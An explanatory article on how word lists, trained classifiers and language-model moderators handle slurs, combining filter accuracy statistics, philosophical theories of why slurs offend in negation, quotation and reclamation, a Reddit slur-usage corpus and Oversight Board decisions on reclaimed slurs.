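# Slurs in context: why composite, mixed-language and borrowed insults escape word lists

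## Slurs, offensive words and automated filters

A slur is a word that conventionally demeans people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic, religious or sexual one. Social networks and AI developers run automated filters over text to find slurs and other abuse, because users write far more than human moderators can read. Twitter users posted 375 million public tweets and retweets on one day in September 2022, the day audited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026).

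The simplest filter checks each message against a list of banned or suspect words. It flags harmless sentences that contain a listed word and misses vicious ones that don't. Newer filters learn from labelled examples or apply rules written in ordinary language. They can take the rest of the sentence into account, but they still make both mistakes.

### Slurs, insults, profanity and hate speech

Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, describe slurs as expressions that denigrate people "purely on the basis of group membership". Someone who uses a slur for women against a woman, for example, condemns her for being a woman. People use general insults such as "jerk" or "idiot" to condemn one person, usually for something that person did.

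Profanity covers taboo words for the body and its functions, along with words people shout in an outburst, and it needs no target. A linguistics textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *Derogation, toxicity, and power imbalances*, gives the example of someone who spills coffee and says "Shit!" in front of a grandmother. She may take offence, but the speaker has put nobody down. The chapter separates offence, the effect on people who hear a word, from derogation, the contempt a speaker expresses. Derogation can also occur without offence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* points out that a speaker who uses the n-word at a Ku Klux Klan rally derogates Black people even if none are there to be offended. An "offensive term" is any word likely to give offence, whether slur, general insult or profanity.

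A message can be hate speech whatever words it contains. The term has no single agreed definition. In *Hate Speech*, Barnes (2022) describes four bases that lawyers and philosophers have used to define it: the harm the speech causes, the kinds of words in it, the ideas it conveys, and its bearing on people's dignity. Barnes lists "Arabs out of France" among examples of speech that countries have punished or tried to punish. All four words are ordinary, so a definition based on vocabulary would not cover it.

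For their audit, Tonneau and colleagues asked trained native speakers to label each tweet as hate, offensive or neutral. Hate attacks a protected group, meaning one defined by a trait such as race, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, or incites violence against it. Offensive tweets use abusive or profane language but don't target a protected group.

A slur can also appear in a message that is not hate speech, and people as well as word lists can misclassify such a message. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) describes a tweet asking why nobody was boycotting a sports team whose name is a slur for Native Americans. The writer was objecting to racism, but paid workers labelled the tweet as hate speech, probably because they skimmed it and reacted to the word.

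| Message | Slur | General insult | Profanity | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shit!", over spilled coffee | no | no | yes | no |
| "You idiot", to a friend who lost the keys | no | yes | no | no |
| "Arabs out of France" | no | no | no | yes, on many definitions |
| The tweet urging a boycott of the team | yes | no | no | no |

Foster (2024), in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, notes that everyone agrees on the worst slurs but that it remains unsettled how far the term "slur" extends. Some philosophers would reserve it for words aimed at oppressed groups or at traits people cannot control. Stojnić and Lepore hold that a slur can also denigrate people for their ideology, so they could classify a contemptuous name for the followers of a political movement as a slur, while others could consider it only an insult.

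Platforms also change their definitions of hate speech. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, loosened its rules in January 2025. The Intercept (2025) reported that its guidance then allowed the sentence "Migrants are no better than vomit" but called for removing "Muslims make me want to throw up", on the ground that it describes a group as causing sickness. Neither sentence contains a slur. Any figure for how much hate speech a filter catches therefore depends on whose definition the testers used.

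### The word and its use

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the noun "slur", a word conventionally used to derogate people, from the verb, which describes something a person does to someone. It adds that people can slur without speaking, for instance by giving a Nazi salute in front of a Jewish person. Philosophers disagree about how much of a slur's contempt is part of its meaning, but the distinction matters for filtering whichever theory is right, because word lists contain slurs in the noun's sense, while most moderation rules prohibit the act.

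*Hateful Conduct*, Meta's rule for ordinary posts, prohibits content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". It allows people to repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, and to use one about themselves or in an empowering way, provided their intention is clear. The version for advertisers drops those exceptions and bans slurs "in any context". A word list could enforce the advertising rule fairly well, but not the rule for posts, because it can't show why someone used a word.

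Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) describes how the company builds and applies its lists. Regional teams propose a word and collect at least 50 pieces of content that contain it. Policy staff review the evidence, and the company audits the lists every year to check that each word is still offensive. Each list covers one market, meaning a region or community, because countries that share a language do not necessarily share its slurs. The lists come with guidance on acceptable uses, and human reviewers try to determine how each post uses the word. If the context is missing and no acceptable use is apparent, they lean towards treating the post as a violation, so they can end up judging a short post with no surrounding conversation by the word alone.

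### How filters reach a verdict

A word-list filter searches the text for each entry on its list and reports whether it finds a match. Matching rules differ, for example in whether an entry counts inside a longer word, but the result never depends on what the sentence means. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested one such list in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a set of sexual terms that developers have used to clean web text before training language models on it. The filter removes any sentence containing a listed term, whatever the rest of the sentence is about. The method is fast, and anyone can see which word triggered a removal.

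To train a classifier, developers collect thousands of texts that people have already marked as acceptable or unacceptable, and a training program adjusts the model until its output resembles those labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) stresses that this type of classifier never has access to the written policy and has to infer it from what the rejected examples have in common. The classifier usually produces a score. Perspective API, a free scoring service, rates comments for attributes including toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, which is a much wider notion than hate speech. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* gets a toxicity score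 of 0.9 out of 1.0. Whoever runs the filter must choose a threshold, say 0.8, above which a comment is hidden or goes to a moderator.

A large language model can take the moderation rules themselves as input. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language, as a policy prompt, and submits them with the post. Tonneau and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and a list of its common forms, told it to treat general profanity that targets no identity group as non-hate, and asked for a single digit, 1 for hate or 0 for non-hate. Other systems produce a probability. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the task at Meta as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy, then comparing it with a threshold tuned on a validation set (labelled examples kept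 apart from both the training data and the final test). *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a moderator can change a rule by editing a sentence, without retraining the model, but judges prompts too unstable to rely on alone. OpenAI acknowledges that its own policy-reading models are slow and expensive to run on everything a platform carries, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them.

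Deployed systems often combine these methods. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a safety component in which a keyword engine blocks slurs and other banned strings while trained classifiers check for harmful, erotic and aggressive text. When a classifier flags something, the system can prompt the language model to revise its answer or refuse. In some areas, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the slower model only on the material they flag.

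### Precision, recall and F1

Filters make two kinds of error. A false positive is acceptable text that a filter flags or removes. A false negative is abusive text that it lets through. Two ratios describe how often each happens:

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag: correct flags / all flags.
- Recall is the share of abusive posts that the filter caught: correct flags / all abusive posts.

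A filter's recall, the share of hateful posts it catches, can be much higher than its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a site has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hateful. A filter catches 600 of the hateful posts, so its recall is 60%. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,000, or 1,980 posts. Only 600 of its 2,580 flags are correct, so its precision is about 23%. More than three-quarters of the flagged posts are acceptable, even though the filter flags only 2% of all acceptable posts.

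Plain accuracy hides this. The filter gives the right verdict on 97.6% of all posts, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right on 99%. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines the two ratios and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the invented filter, F1 is about 0.34.

A filter's precision depends heavily on how rare hate speech is. On a test set in which half the posts are hateful, the same invented filter's precision would rise to about 97%, because there are far fewer acceptable posts for it to flag by mistake. Hate speech is much rarer on real platforms. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged across eight languages, and at that rate the filter's precision would drop to about 8%. This largely explains why filters with excellent published scores disappoint in use. On the study's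 representative sample, none of the trained classifiers had both high precision and high recall at any threshold, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. The classifiers were better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful ones fell within the top 3.2% of scores, which is good enough to decide what human moderators should read first.

Two models with similar F1 scores can also make different kinds of errors. In one hate-speech test in *CoPE* (2025), a paper introducing a small moderation model, Llama-3.1-8B had 59% precision and 96% recall, while LlamaGuard3-8B had 88% precision and 64% recall. Their F1 scores were 73% and 74%. Llama-3.1-8B would suit a team that has people to check every flag, while LlamaGuard3-8B is safer where the system removes flagged posts automatically.

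Averages over several categories need the same caution. Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier to sort tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but for hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61. The far more numerous offensive tweets had raised the overall score. More recent work often reports macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) found that a kind of model that picks from a fixed set of answers according to written criteria came within 1.6 macro-F1 points of the best commercial language model on a set of diagnostic cases, at about 97% lower cost.

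All these figures are based on treating human labels as correct, but people disagree about the labels. Three people labelled each tweet in the Twitter audit, and their agreement was only moderate (0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some of a filter's apparent errors are on posts that careful readers would also disagree about.

### What the errors cost

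When filters miss abuse, its targets can still read it. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that users of the eight languages posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online. Filters are only partly to blame, since the figure reflects the whole moderation system. The researchers attributed it mainly to how few reviewers the platform paid for.

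Filters often wrongly flag the people they are supposed to protect, because those people talk about their own groups and the abuse they receive. Stranisci and colleagues ran word lists, classifiers and language-model filters over web sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. A list of sexual vocabulary matched 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. Qwen3Guard, a language-model filter from Alibaba, flagged 68.3% and 43.6% respectively. A list of racist and misogynist slurs matched a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people, because it contained no vocabulary related to transgender people.

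Two annotators then read 500 of the study's sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators were deciding what to keep as training text for language models, so the figure does not measure how often the filters would be wrong on a social network.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that removing a post that set out to reclaim slurs was inconsistent with Meta's own values. The Board was also concerned that the company was applying its exceptions unevenly to speech from marginalised groups. CYRILLA, an online collection of digital-rights law, reproduces the decision.

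## Why the same slur can insult in one sentence and not in another

The same slur can appear in a threat, a court ruling, a dictionary and a request to stop using it. Knowing what makes a slur offensive helps to decide which of these uses insult anyone. Philosophers have traced the offence to the word's meaning, to an attitude the word expresses, to the speaker's choice of it over a neutral word, or to a social ban on saying it.

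Much of the argument involves the difference between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that Rome is old uses the word "Rome" to talk about a city. Someone who says that "Rome" has four letters mentions it, to talk about the word. Stojnić and Lepore avoid printing real slurs by testing theories on "mudblood", which bigots in the Harry Potter novels call wizards with non-wizard parents. The neutral term is "muggle-born". The hard cases look like this:

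- Negation: "Hermione is not a mudblood."
- Question: "Is Hermione a mudblood?"
- Reported speech: "Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood."
- Quotation: "'Mudblood' has eight letters."
- Dictionary entry: "Mudblood: an offensive term for a muggle-born wizard."
- Condemnation: "'Mudblood' is a slur, so stop saying it."
- Innocent homonym: an unrelated word with the same spelling or sound. Mechanics, for example, shorten "transmission" to a word that is also a slur for transgender people.

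Ordinary words lose their force in most of these settings. "Mary is not Italian" doesn't attribute anything to Mary, and "Steve is not a bastard" doesn't disparage Steve. But "Hermione is not a mudblood", which doesn't insult Hermione, still insults muggle-born wizards in general. Linguists say that the offence "projects" out of the negation. Quotation normally removes whatever a word conveys, so someone who says that "ouch" has four letters isn't expressing pain. With real slurs, however, the offence often survives quotation too.

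### Offence as part of the meaning

Most people would probably say that slurs offend because of what they mean. The philosopher Christopher Hom turned this into a detailed theory in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets* (2008). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Speakers don't fix the meanings of their words on their own. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elm by "elm", because the wider community connects the word with the tree.
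2. Racist institutions give slurs their meanings in a similar way. Such an institution combines an ideology, which attributes bad qualities to a group, with a set of discriminatory practices.
3. A slur therefore means something like "ought to suffer these practices, because of having these bad qualities, because of belonging to this group".
4. Nobody ought to suffer discrimination for belonging to a group, so the slur is not true of anyone.

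On this theory, Draco says something false when he calls Hermione a mudblood, and a critic can truthfully answer that there are no mudbloods, only muggle-born wizards. Hom (2025) argues in *Inflammatory Content* that this is an advantage over rival theories on which a slur and its neutral counterpart apply to the same people. Those theories imply that "all muggle-borns are mudbloods" is true, and as certain as "all muggle-borns are muggle-born".

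Negation is the obvious difficulty for Hom's theory. The theory implies that there are no mudbloods, so "Hermione is not a mudblood" is true, and Hom has to explain why it offends. The philosopher Mark Richard raised a similar problem about conditionals. "If any mudbloods apply, don't hire them" would be acceptable on Hom's theory, because the condition is never met, but no decent employer would endorse it.

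Hom replies by separating assertion from predication, the mental act of applying a property to something. The negated sentence doesn't assert that Hermione is a mudblood, but anyone who understands it still has to sort her by the bigot's category. Decent hearers find that disturbing in itself. The speaker also implies that the category is a proper way to divide people. The same reply covers questions and reports.

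Hom argues that speakers can use quotations and homonyms for "linguistic ventriloquism", saying something technically defensible in order to set off a slur's offensive content. Hearers who live with widespread racism can't easily rule out that intent, even when the speaker is innocent. Hom accepts that a teacher or a judge can have a legitimate reason to say a slur.

An objection from another philosopher, Robin Jeshion, applies to the part of the reply that depends on implication. Speakers can usually withdraw an implication, but a sentence with a slur in it is still derogatory if the speaker adds "I don't mean anything derogatory". The objection doesn't affect the point about disturbing categories. But the explanation of quotation relies on hearers' suspicions about the speaker, and a supporter of almost any other theory could use it too.

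Stojnić and Lepore object to the idea that slurs have a derogatory meaning. "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" is unpleasant but not incoherent, unlike "two weeks, but not a fortnight." They argue that a competent speaker can deny any particular derogatory content and still use the word. Hom replies that people can use a word competently without knowing its full meaning, just as they used "water" long before anyone knew its chemistry.

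If Hom is right, a filter should look for sentences that apply the slur to people, and it shouldn't exempt negations, questions or reports. Sentences about the word itself would be harder to classify, since the filter would have to estimate whether the writer had a hidden motive.

### Offence as an attitude

Other philosophers separate the contempt from the factual claim. The linguist Christopher Potts modelled this numerically in 2007. Potts represents one person's feelings about another as an interval between −1 and 1:

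⟨Bill [−1, 1] George⟩

This interval stands for indifference. If Bill calls George a slur, it might shrink to [−0.5, 0], which represents negative feelings. A narrower interval means a stronger feeling. The slur changes the interval without changing what the sentence claims about George, so adding "not" doesn't cancel the negative feeling. The model therefore handles negation and questions easily. It also fits many cases of reported speech, since a person who repeats Draco's claim in Draco's terms sounds as if they share his view.

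The model does not easily explain what is special about slurs. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Bill could lower the interval just as well by complaining that George is late and badly dressed. In 2013 the philosopher Elisabeth Camp offered a richer theory, in which a slur signals allegiance to a perspective, an intuitive way of thinking about a whole group. Hearing the word can bring that perspective to mind, which helps explain why bystanders sometimes feel complicit. Critics answer that signalling a perspective does not usually make others feel complicit. For example, a bumper sticker for a libertarian politician doesn't make other drivers feel they have taken part in libertarianism.

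Quotation causes more difficulty for Potts than for Camp. Words such as "ouch" express nothing when someone merely mentions them, so a slur that works by expressing an attitude should also be harmless inside quotation marks. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, replies that a theory of contempt doesn't have to explain every kind of offence. On Jeshion's theory, slurs express contempt by convention, and speakers derogate their targets whether or not anyone takes offence. The word may also upset people by calling up stereotypes, recalling a history of oppression or breaking a taboo. Jeshion concedes that philosophers can't add mechanisms at will and still claim to have explained something. But these mechanisms are plausible independently of the dispute, and it would be surprising if a single cause produced every bad reaction to a slur.

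A filter built on this approach would have to identify an attitude, and ordinary sentiment analysis, which scores text as positive or negative, could easily pick the wrong one. Someone who says "I love them, they're my favourite people" with a slur in place of "them" still derogates the group, because the word conveys contempt by convention, whatever the speaker's mood. An angry post that condemns the slur has a negative tone but expresses no contempt for the group. The filter would also have to work out whether the attitude in a report belongs to the writer or to the person they are reporting. Speakers can distance themselves from a slur with a change of tone or a gesture, and writers can use quotation marks, though not all of them do.

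### Offence as a choice of word

Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's *The Pragmatics of Slurs* (2017) and Geoffrey Nunberg's *The Social Life of Slurs* (2018) start from the fact that speakers usually have an alternative to a slur. Draco could have said "muggle-born", which can have the same literal meaning as "mudblood". Everyone in his world knows which wizards say "mudblood" and what they think of the people they apply it to. By choosing that word, Draco gives hearers a reason to conclude that he shares those wizards' contempt, which Bolinger emphasizes, or that he sides with them, which Nunberg emphasizes.

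This explains why a slur can still insult in negations, questions and many reports, since the speaker has chosen it over the neutral word in all of them. It also explains why people tolerate slurs in dictionaries. A dictionary has to print "mudblood" to define it and can't substitute "muggle-born", so printing the word shows no preference for it. Similarly, a writer quoting a slur can't swap in the neutral word, but can often use a mask such as "the n-word". Readers may therefore draw conclusions about a writer who spells the slur out when a mask would do.

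Stojnić and Lepore reply that speakers can withdraw messages they convey in this indirect way, whereas a slur still offends whatever disclaimer the speaker adds. They also doubt that such a theory can specify a message that ordinary speakers recognise and that explains why some slurs for a group are worse than others. Defenders can reasonably answer the first objection by saying that a choice of word is evidence about the speaker, much as a badge is, and remains so even if the speaker denies what it suggests.

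A harder case is a speaker who grew up hearing only the slur and never learned a neutral word. This speaker hasn't chosen the slur over an alternative, yet the word could still demean the people it names. Timothy Williamson used this example against a different theory.

The theory suggests a fairly simple test. A filter could replace the slur with the neutral term and check whether the sentence still serves its purpose. "Is Hermione muggle-born?" would get the same information as the original question, so the writer didn't need the slur. "'Muggle-born' has eight letters" is false, so the writer did need the slur, or at least a masked form of it. The test also protects victims, because if Hermione writes "he called me a mudblood", using the neutral term would remove her reason for complaining.

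### Offence as a broken ban

Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued instead in *Slurring Words* (2013) that slurs are prohibited words and that saying one offends the people to whom the prohibition matters. They rely largely on the example of quotation. A quoted word doesn't express its usual meaning or the speaker's attitude, but a quoted slur still offends, so they conclude that the offence must come from something else. This fits well with people's habit of saying "the n-word" even when they are only discussing the word. A ban on a word applies in every kind of sentence, so a slur offends for the same reason in negations, questions, reports and quotations.

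Critics object that the explanation reverses cause and effect, since communities presumably ban a slur because there is something wrong with it. The philosopher Daniel Whiting imagines a society so prejudiced that nobody objects to slurs, not even their targets, who have come to accept the prejudice. That society has no ban, but slurs could still derogate there. The theory also does little to explain how slurs spread prejudice. And it seems to predict too much offence, because a dictionary entry breaks the ban just as a racist's shout does. Anderson and Lepore can answer that offence depends on who cares about the ban, and that readers may not apply it to dictionaries. They would then need to explain such exceptions, and the most natural explanation involves contempt.

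If they are right, even mentioning a slur offends, and a word list is close to the correct tool. The list would catch a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, and on this theory that post does break the rule. Meta's rule for advertisers works this way, but the exceptions in its rule for ordinary posts make more sense if a slur is wrong mainly because it expresses contempt.

The theories differ most clearly if each has to rely on its central claim alone, before its defenders add anything:

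| Case | Meaning | Attitude | Choice of word | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation or question | no offence | offence | offence | offence |
| Reported speech | no offence by the reporter | offence | offence, if a neutral word would do | offence |
| Quotation, dictionary entry or condemnation of the word | no offence | no offence on Potts's model; some on Camp's | no offence, unless a mask would do | offence |
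| Innocent homonym | no offence | no offence | offence only if the choice looks deliberate | no offence |

### Words that only look or sound like slurs

People sometimes take offence at an innocent word that sounds like a slur, which none of the theories straightforwardly predicts. In 1999 a white aide to the mayor of Washington, DC described a budget with an old-fashioned word for "stingy" that resembles the n-word but has a different origin, and a Black colleague complained. In 2020 a professor at the University of Southern California told a class that Mandarin speakers fill pauses with 那个, which can sound like the n-word, and some students said that hearing it had hurt them.

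The idea of a suspicious choice fits the budget case fairly well, because the aide could have used several more common synonyms. It is a poor fit for the lecture, where the professor was discussing that particular Mandarin expression and, according to Stojnić and Lepore, had explained beforehand which word was coming and from which language.

Such cases led the two philosophers to abandon explanations based on meanings or bans, including the ban theory that Lepore had helped to develop. They now argue that a slur offends because its "articulations", meaning its spoken and written forms, have acquired bad associations. They support this with words that are offensive only in some spellings. Chinese writers, for example, once wrote the names of some peoples with a character containing the sign for "beast", though the names sounded the same as in their inoffensive spellings. Asterisks likewise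 soften a slur without changing which word it is.

Hom answers that "chin" and "sink" resemble a slur for Chinese people but don't have its effect, while racists have used "Monday" as a code word for the n-word, which it doesn't resemble. Mandarin speakers have said 那个 billions of times, almost always without anyone thinking of the n-word. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, argues that the sound of a slur offends because hearers recognise a particular word in it. Stone (2025) accepts that some associations belong to sounds and spellings but holds that bans and associations with words and concepts also play a role.

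A word that resembles a slur insults only if the setting also brings the slur to mind, as it might when a white official speaks to a mostly Black audience. A filter that matches spellings can't take the setting into account, so it would treat a mechanic's shorthand for "transmission" as an insult to transgender people.

Jeshion's position seems the most useful for moderation because it separates derogation from offence. Platforms may reasonably want to address both, but they need different evidence for each. A word-list match is decent evidence that some readers will be offended, but much weaker evidence that the writer was expressing contempt.

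### Four kinds of slur use on Reddit

How much weaker depends on how people use the words. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, studied this on Reddit with three slurs that target gay men, Black people and transgender people. They started with 2.6 million comments from 2007 to 2019 that contained one of the words or its plural, and selected 40,000 to label. To capture a range of uses, they drew on communities that supported the targeted groups, communities hostile to those groups, and general discussion forums.

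The labels come partly from Hom's 2008 paper, which distinguishes derogatory uses, reclaimed uses and uses that are neither. Kurrek and colleagues describe Hom's theory as an "expressive" one, although it concerns what makes sentences true or false, but their labels don't depend on that. They added homonyms after reading the data. Their scheme has these four categories:

- **Derogatory** uses express contempt for a person or group. They include insults aimed at an individual, slurs standing alone, sexualised uses and slurs that writers turn on themselves.
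- **Appropriative** uses are reclaimed ones, in which members of the targeted group give the word a purpose of their own and it loses its derogatory force.
- **Non-derogatory, non-appropriative** uses cover discussion of the word, direct quotation, memories of abuse, objections to the slur and sarcasm at the expense of bigots. The word keeps its force, but the writer isn't using it to derogate. "Non-derogatory" below refers to this category alone.
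- **Homonyms** are unrelated meanings, such as the car part.

The scheme treats negation much as the philosophers do. "Don't be a [slur]" counts as derogatory because it uses the group as an example of what not to be, even though it doesn't call the addressee the slur. Annotators labelled comments containing several slurs by the most derogatory use.

Twenty annotators labelled the comments after two days of training. The researchers chose them from 412 applicants and paired people who differed as much as possible in ethnicity, gender and sexuality. They removed 189 comments as noise, which left 39,811. When the two annotators disagreed, the researchers decided the label.

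| Label | Comments | Share of corpus | Comments with that final label on which the annotators had disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 51.6% | 9.0% |
| Non-derogatory | 16,729 | 42.0% | 35.4% |
| Homonym | 1,998 | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Appropriative | 553 | 1.4% | 68.0% |

Every comment in the corpus contains at least one of three slurs, so a filter that flagged those words would flag every comment. If only derogatory uses broke the rules, about 52% of its flags would be correct. This figure doesn't apply to Reddit as a whole, because the researchers deliberately looked for communities where people use slurs in non-derogatory ways and left out the shortest and longest quarters of the comments.

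About 59% of comments with the slurs for gay men and transgender people were derogatory, compared with 38% for the n-word. Nearly all the homonyms (95.9%) involved the slur for transgender people, because drivers use it for transmissions and skateboarders for a type of ramp riding. Only 0.16% of the n-word comments were appropriative. The search terms probably lowered that figure, since the researchers looked for the standard spelling and its plural, and Black speakers often use a different spelling when they reclaim the word.

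The paired annotators gave the same label to 31,034 comments, or 78%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.60 (Cohen's kappa), and it was lowest for the n-word, at 0.51. Annotators generally recognised contempt but had far more trouble with the uses that a filter should leave alone, partly because they missed satire. In a forum where transgender people parody what others say about them, annotators often took the parody at face value. The researchers re-read 100 comments from that forum that annotators had labelled derogatory, this time with the whole thread and the writers' posting histories, and disagreed with 44 of the labels. The forum is an extreme case, but the result suggests that the corpus overstates contempt in places where people joke about their own group.

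Kurrek and colleagues also ran 100 comments from each category through the 2020 version of Perspective API. Non-derogatory and appropriative comments received toxicity scores as high as derogatory ones. A comment in which the writer told someone that a word was a slur scored 0.953. Another, in which the writer recalled a stranger shouting slurs at them, scored 0.889.

The mix of uses also depends on where people post. Saleem (2021), in *Abusive Language Through the Lens of Online Communities*, applied the categories to several platforms and found hardly any non-derogatory uses on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A crude word list would wrongly flag fewer comments on such a site than on Reddit. Saleem also found that giving classifiers information about the Reddit community in which each comment appeared reduced their false positives, and that the same kind of context helped human readers.

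## Reclaimed slurs and who is speaking

Whether some slurs are insults depends mainly on who wrote them, and knowing which community a comment appeared in doesn't tell a reader that. In a reclaimed use, members of the targeted group say the slur to express pride, solidarity or familiarity. The same word from an outsider is usually still an insult.

Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, people openly adopt the slur as a name for their group and present it as acceptable. Queer Nation activists did this when they chanted "We're here! We're queer! Get used to it!" In insular reclamation, people use the word among themselves as a sign of camaraderie, but it stays unacceptable as a public name for the group. The usual example is the n-word between Black friends. Bianchi (2024), in *Call me by my name*, draws a similar line between political campaigns and "friendship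 contexts", where people use the word as banter or endearment without a conscious political aim.

Quotation is different from both. A gay man who writes that a stranger shouted the f-word at him belongs to the targeted group, but he is quoting the slur rather than reclaiming it.

Officials have run into the same problem as filters. *Reclaimed Words and a Meta Oversight Board Decision Reveal Problems with Policing* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes how the US trademark office refused to register the band name The Slants as disparaging to Asians. The band's members are Asian, and their frontman, Simon Tam, had chosen the name to reclaim it. The Supreme Court sided with Tam in 2017.

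Members of a group don't always welcome reclamation. The writer Jabari Asim argues that Black people who embrace the n-word remain tied to the racist ideas behind it. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy answers that many politically assertive African Americans say it in defiance of those ideas.

### Why insiders can say it and outsiders can't

Many philosophers think that a reclaimed slur has simply gained a second, friendly meaning. Anderson and Lepore pointed out that this makes it hard to explain why a white speaker can't use the n-word with its friendly meaning, since anyone can use "bank" to mean the side of a river.

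Ritchie (2017), in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, answers that the second meaning contains the word "we". Suppose someone says "I'm going out with my b-words tonight", with the actual slur for women. On either reading, the speaker is going out with some women. The sentence also conveys one of two further messages:

- Insulting: they are contemptible for being women.
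- Reclaimed: we women are admirable for being women.

"We" has to refer to a group that includes the speaker. A woman can say "We are less likely to contract the disease than men are" and mean women in general, but a man can't. Similarly, a man can't convey the reclaimed message, and if he tries, his hearers are likely to understand the insulting one. Ritchie uses "we" rather than "I" because a woman with a low opinion of herself can still use the reclaimed slur to praise women.

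On this theory, insiders can also use the slur as an insult, since both meanings are open to them. The theory has more trouble explaining the rare outsider whose friends accept the word from them. Ritchie suggests that such a person may count as a member for that conversation, or may strictly speaking still be slurring the group, though everyone present understands that no offence was meant. Cepollaro (2017) replies in *Let's Not Worry about the Reclamation Worry* that Anderson and Lepore's puzzle is not a real problem and doesn't justify giving slurs such a complicated second meaning.

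Bianchi proposed in 2014 that a reclaimed slur keeps its old meaning and that insiders echo it. Someone caught in a downpour may say "lovely weather" to mock the forecast. Similarly, an insider repeats the bigot's word while making it obvious that they reject the bigot's view. On this account, outsiders have trouble using the word this way because hearers can't so easily tell that they reject the insult. The account fits banter well but pride reclamation less well, since on Jeshion's view people who march under the name "queer" are sincere, not ironic.

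Another approach is to study what speakers do with the word. Bianchi's 2024 chapter applies J. L. Austin's theory that saying something can also be an act, such as giving an order. Calling someone a slur ranks them below the speaker. The philosopher Quill Kukla observes that people can insult an equal but can't slur someone as an equal. Targets who reclaim the word refuse that ranking and can use the word to welcome others into the group. Mihaela Popa-Wyatt's *Reclamation* (2020) also explains reclamation through power. According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), Popa-Wyatt includes power relations in a model of speakers' payoffs and argues that stigma people have turned on themselves can stop a whole group from reclaiming a word.

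Experiments by the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues give this approach some support. People who labelled themselves with a slur felt more powerful, and observers also saw them as more powerful and the word as less negative. But successfully echoing the slur or giving it a new meaning could have the same effects, so the experiments don't show which theory is right.

Depending on the theory, a filter would look for signs that the writer rejects the insult, check whether the writer belongs to the group, or consider the relationship between writer and audience. Group membership matters in all the theories, but it is never enough, because members can also slur one another.

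### Five posts that Meta removed by mistake

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), a decision of 16 June, covers five posts that Meta removed under its hateful conduct rules. Users had published them between April and November 2025.

- **Greece:** an Instagram clip from a podcast, in which a drag queen describes their own walk, clothes and behaviour with the Greek equivalent of the f-word.
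- **Germany:** an Instagram video filmed in Berlin by a user who says, in Turkish, that they are probably shocking the city's Turks, and calls themselves the Turkish equivalent.
- **Ecuador:** a Facebook comment that affectionately addresses a friend with a word long used to demean Indigenous and mestizo people from poorer backgrounds.
- **United States:** an Instagram video of a rap battle. A Black rapper repeats the n-word, and a white rapper answers with the same sequence, replacing it with a slur for white people.
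- **India:** a Facebook video in Hindi about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary. The second part of his name is also a caste slur against Dalits, who have reclaimed it over the past decade.

Meta restored all five posts after the Board raised the appeals with it, and accepted in its response, *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), that the removals were errors. Meta noted that the speakers in the Greek and German videos applied the word to themselves on camera, and it pointed to first-person phrasing in the rap battle. It restored the comment from Ecuador because people there often use the word endearingly, and the Indian video because its caption honoured a historical figure. These reasons had little to do with who owned the accounts, and a reviewer who understood the language and local usage could have reached all five decisions from the posts themselves.

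The Board doesn't say whether software or human reviewers removed the posts. Five appeals can't show how often such mistakes happen, but the mistakes are not isolated. In *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), the Oversight Board overturned the removal of a post from an account about queer narratives in Arabic history and popular culture. Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) concerns a Brazilian Portuguese tribute to older women's love stories, which the company had removed over a reclaimed slur for lesbians.

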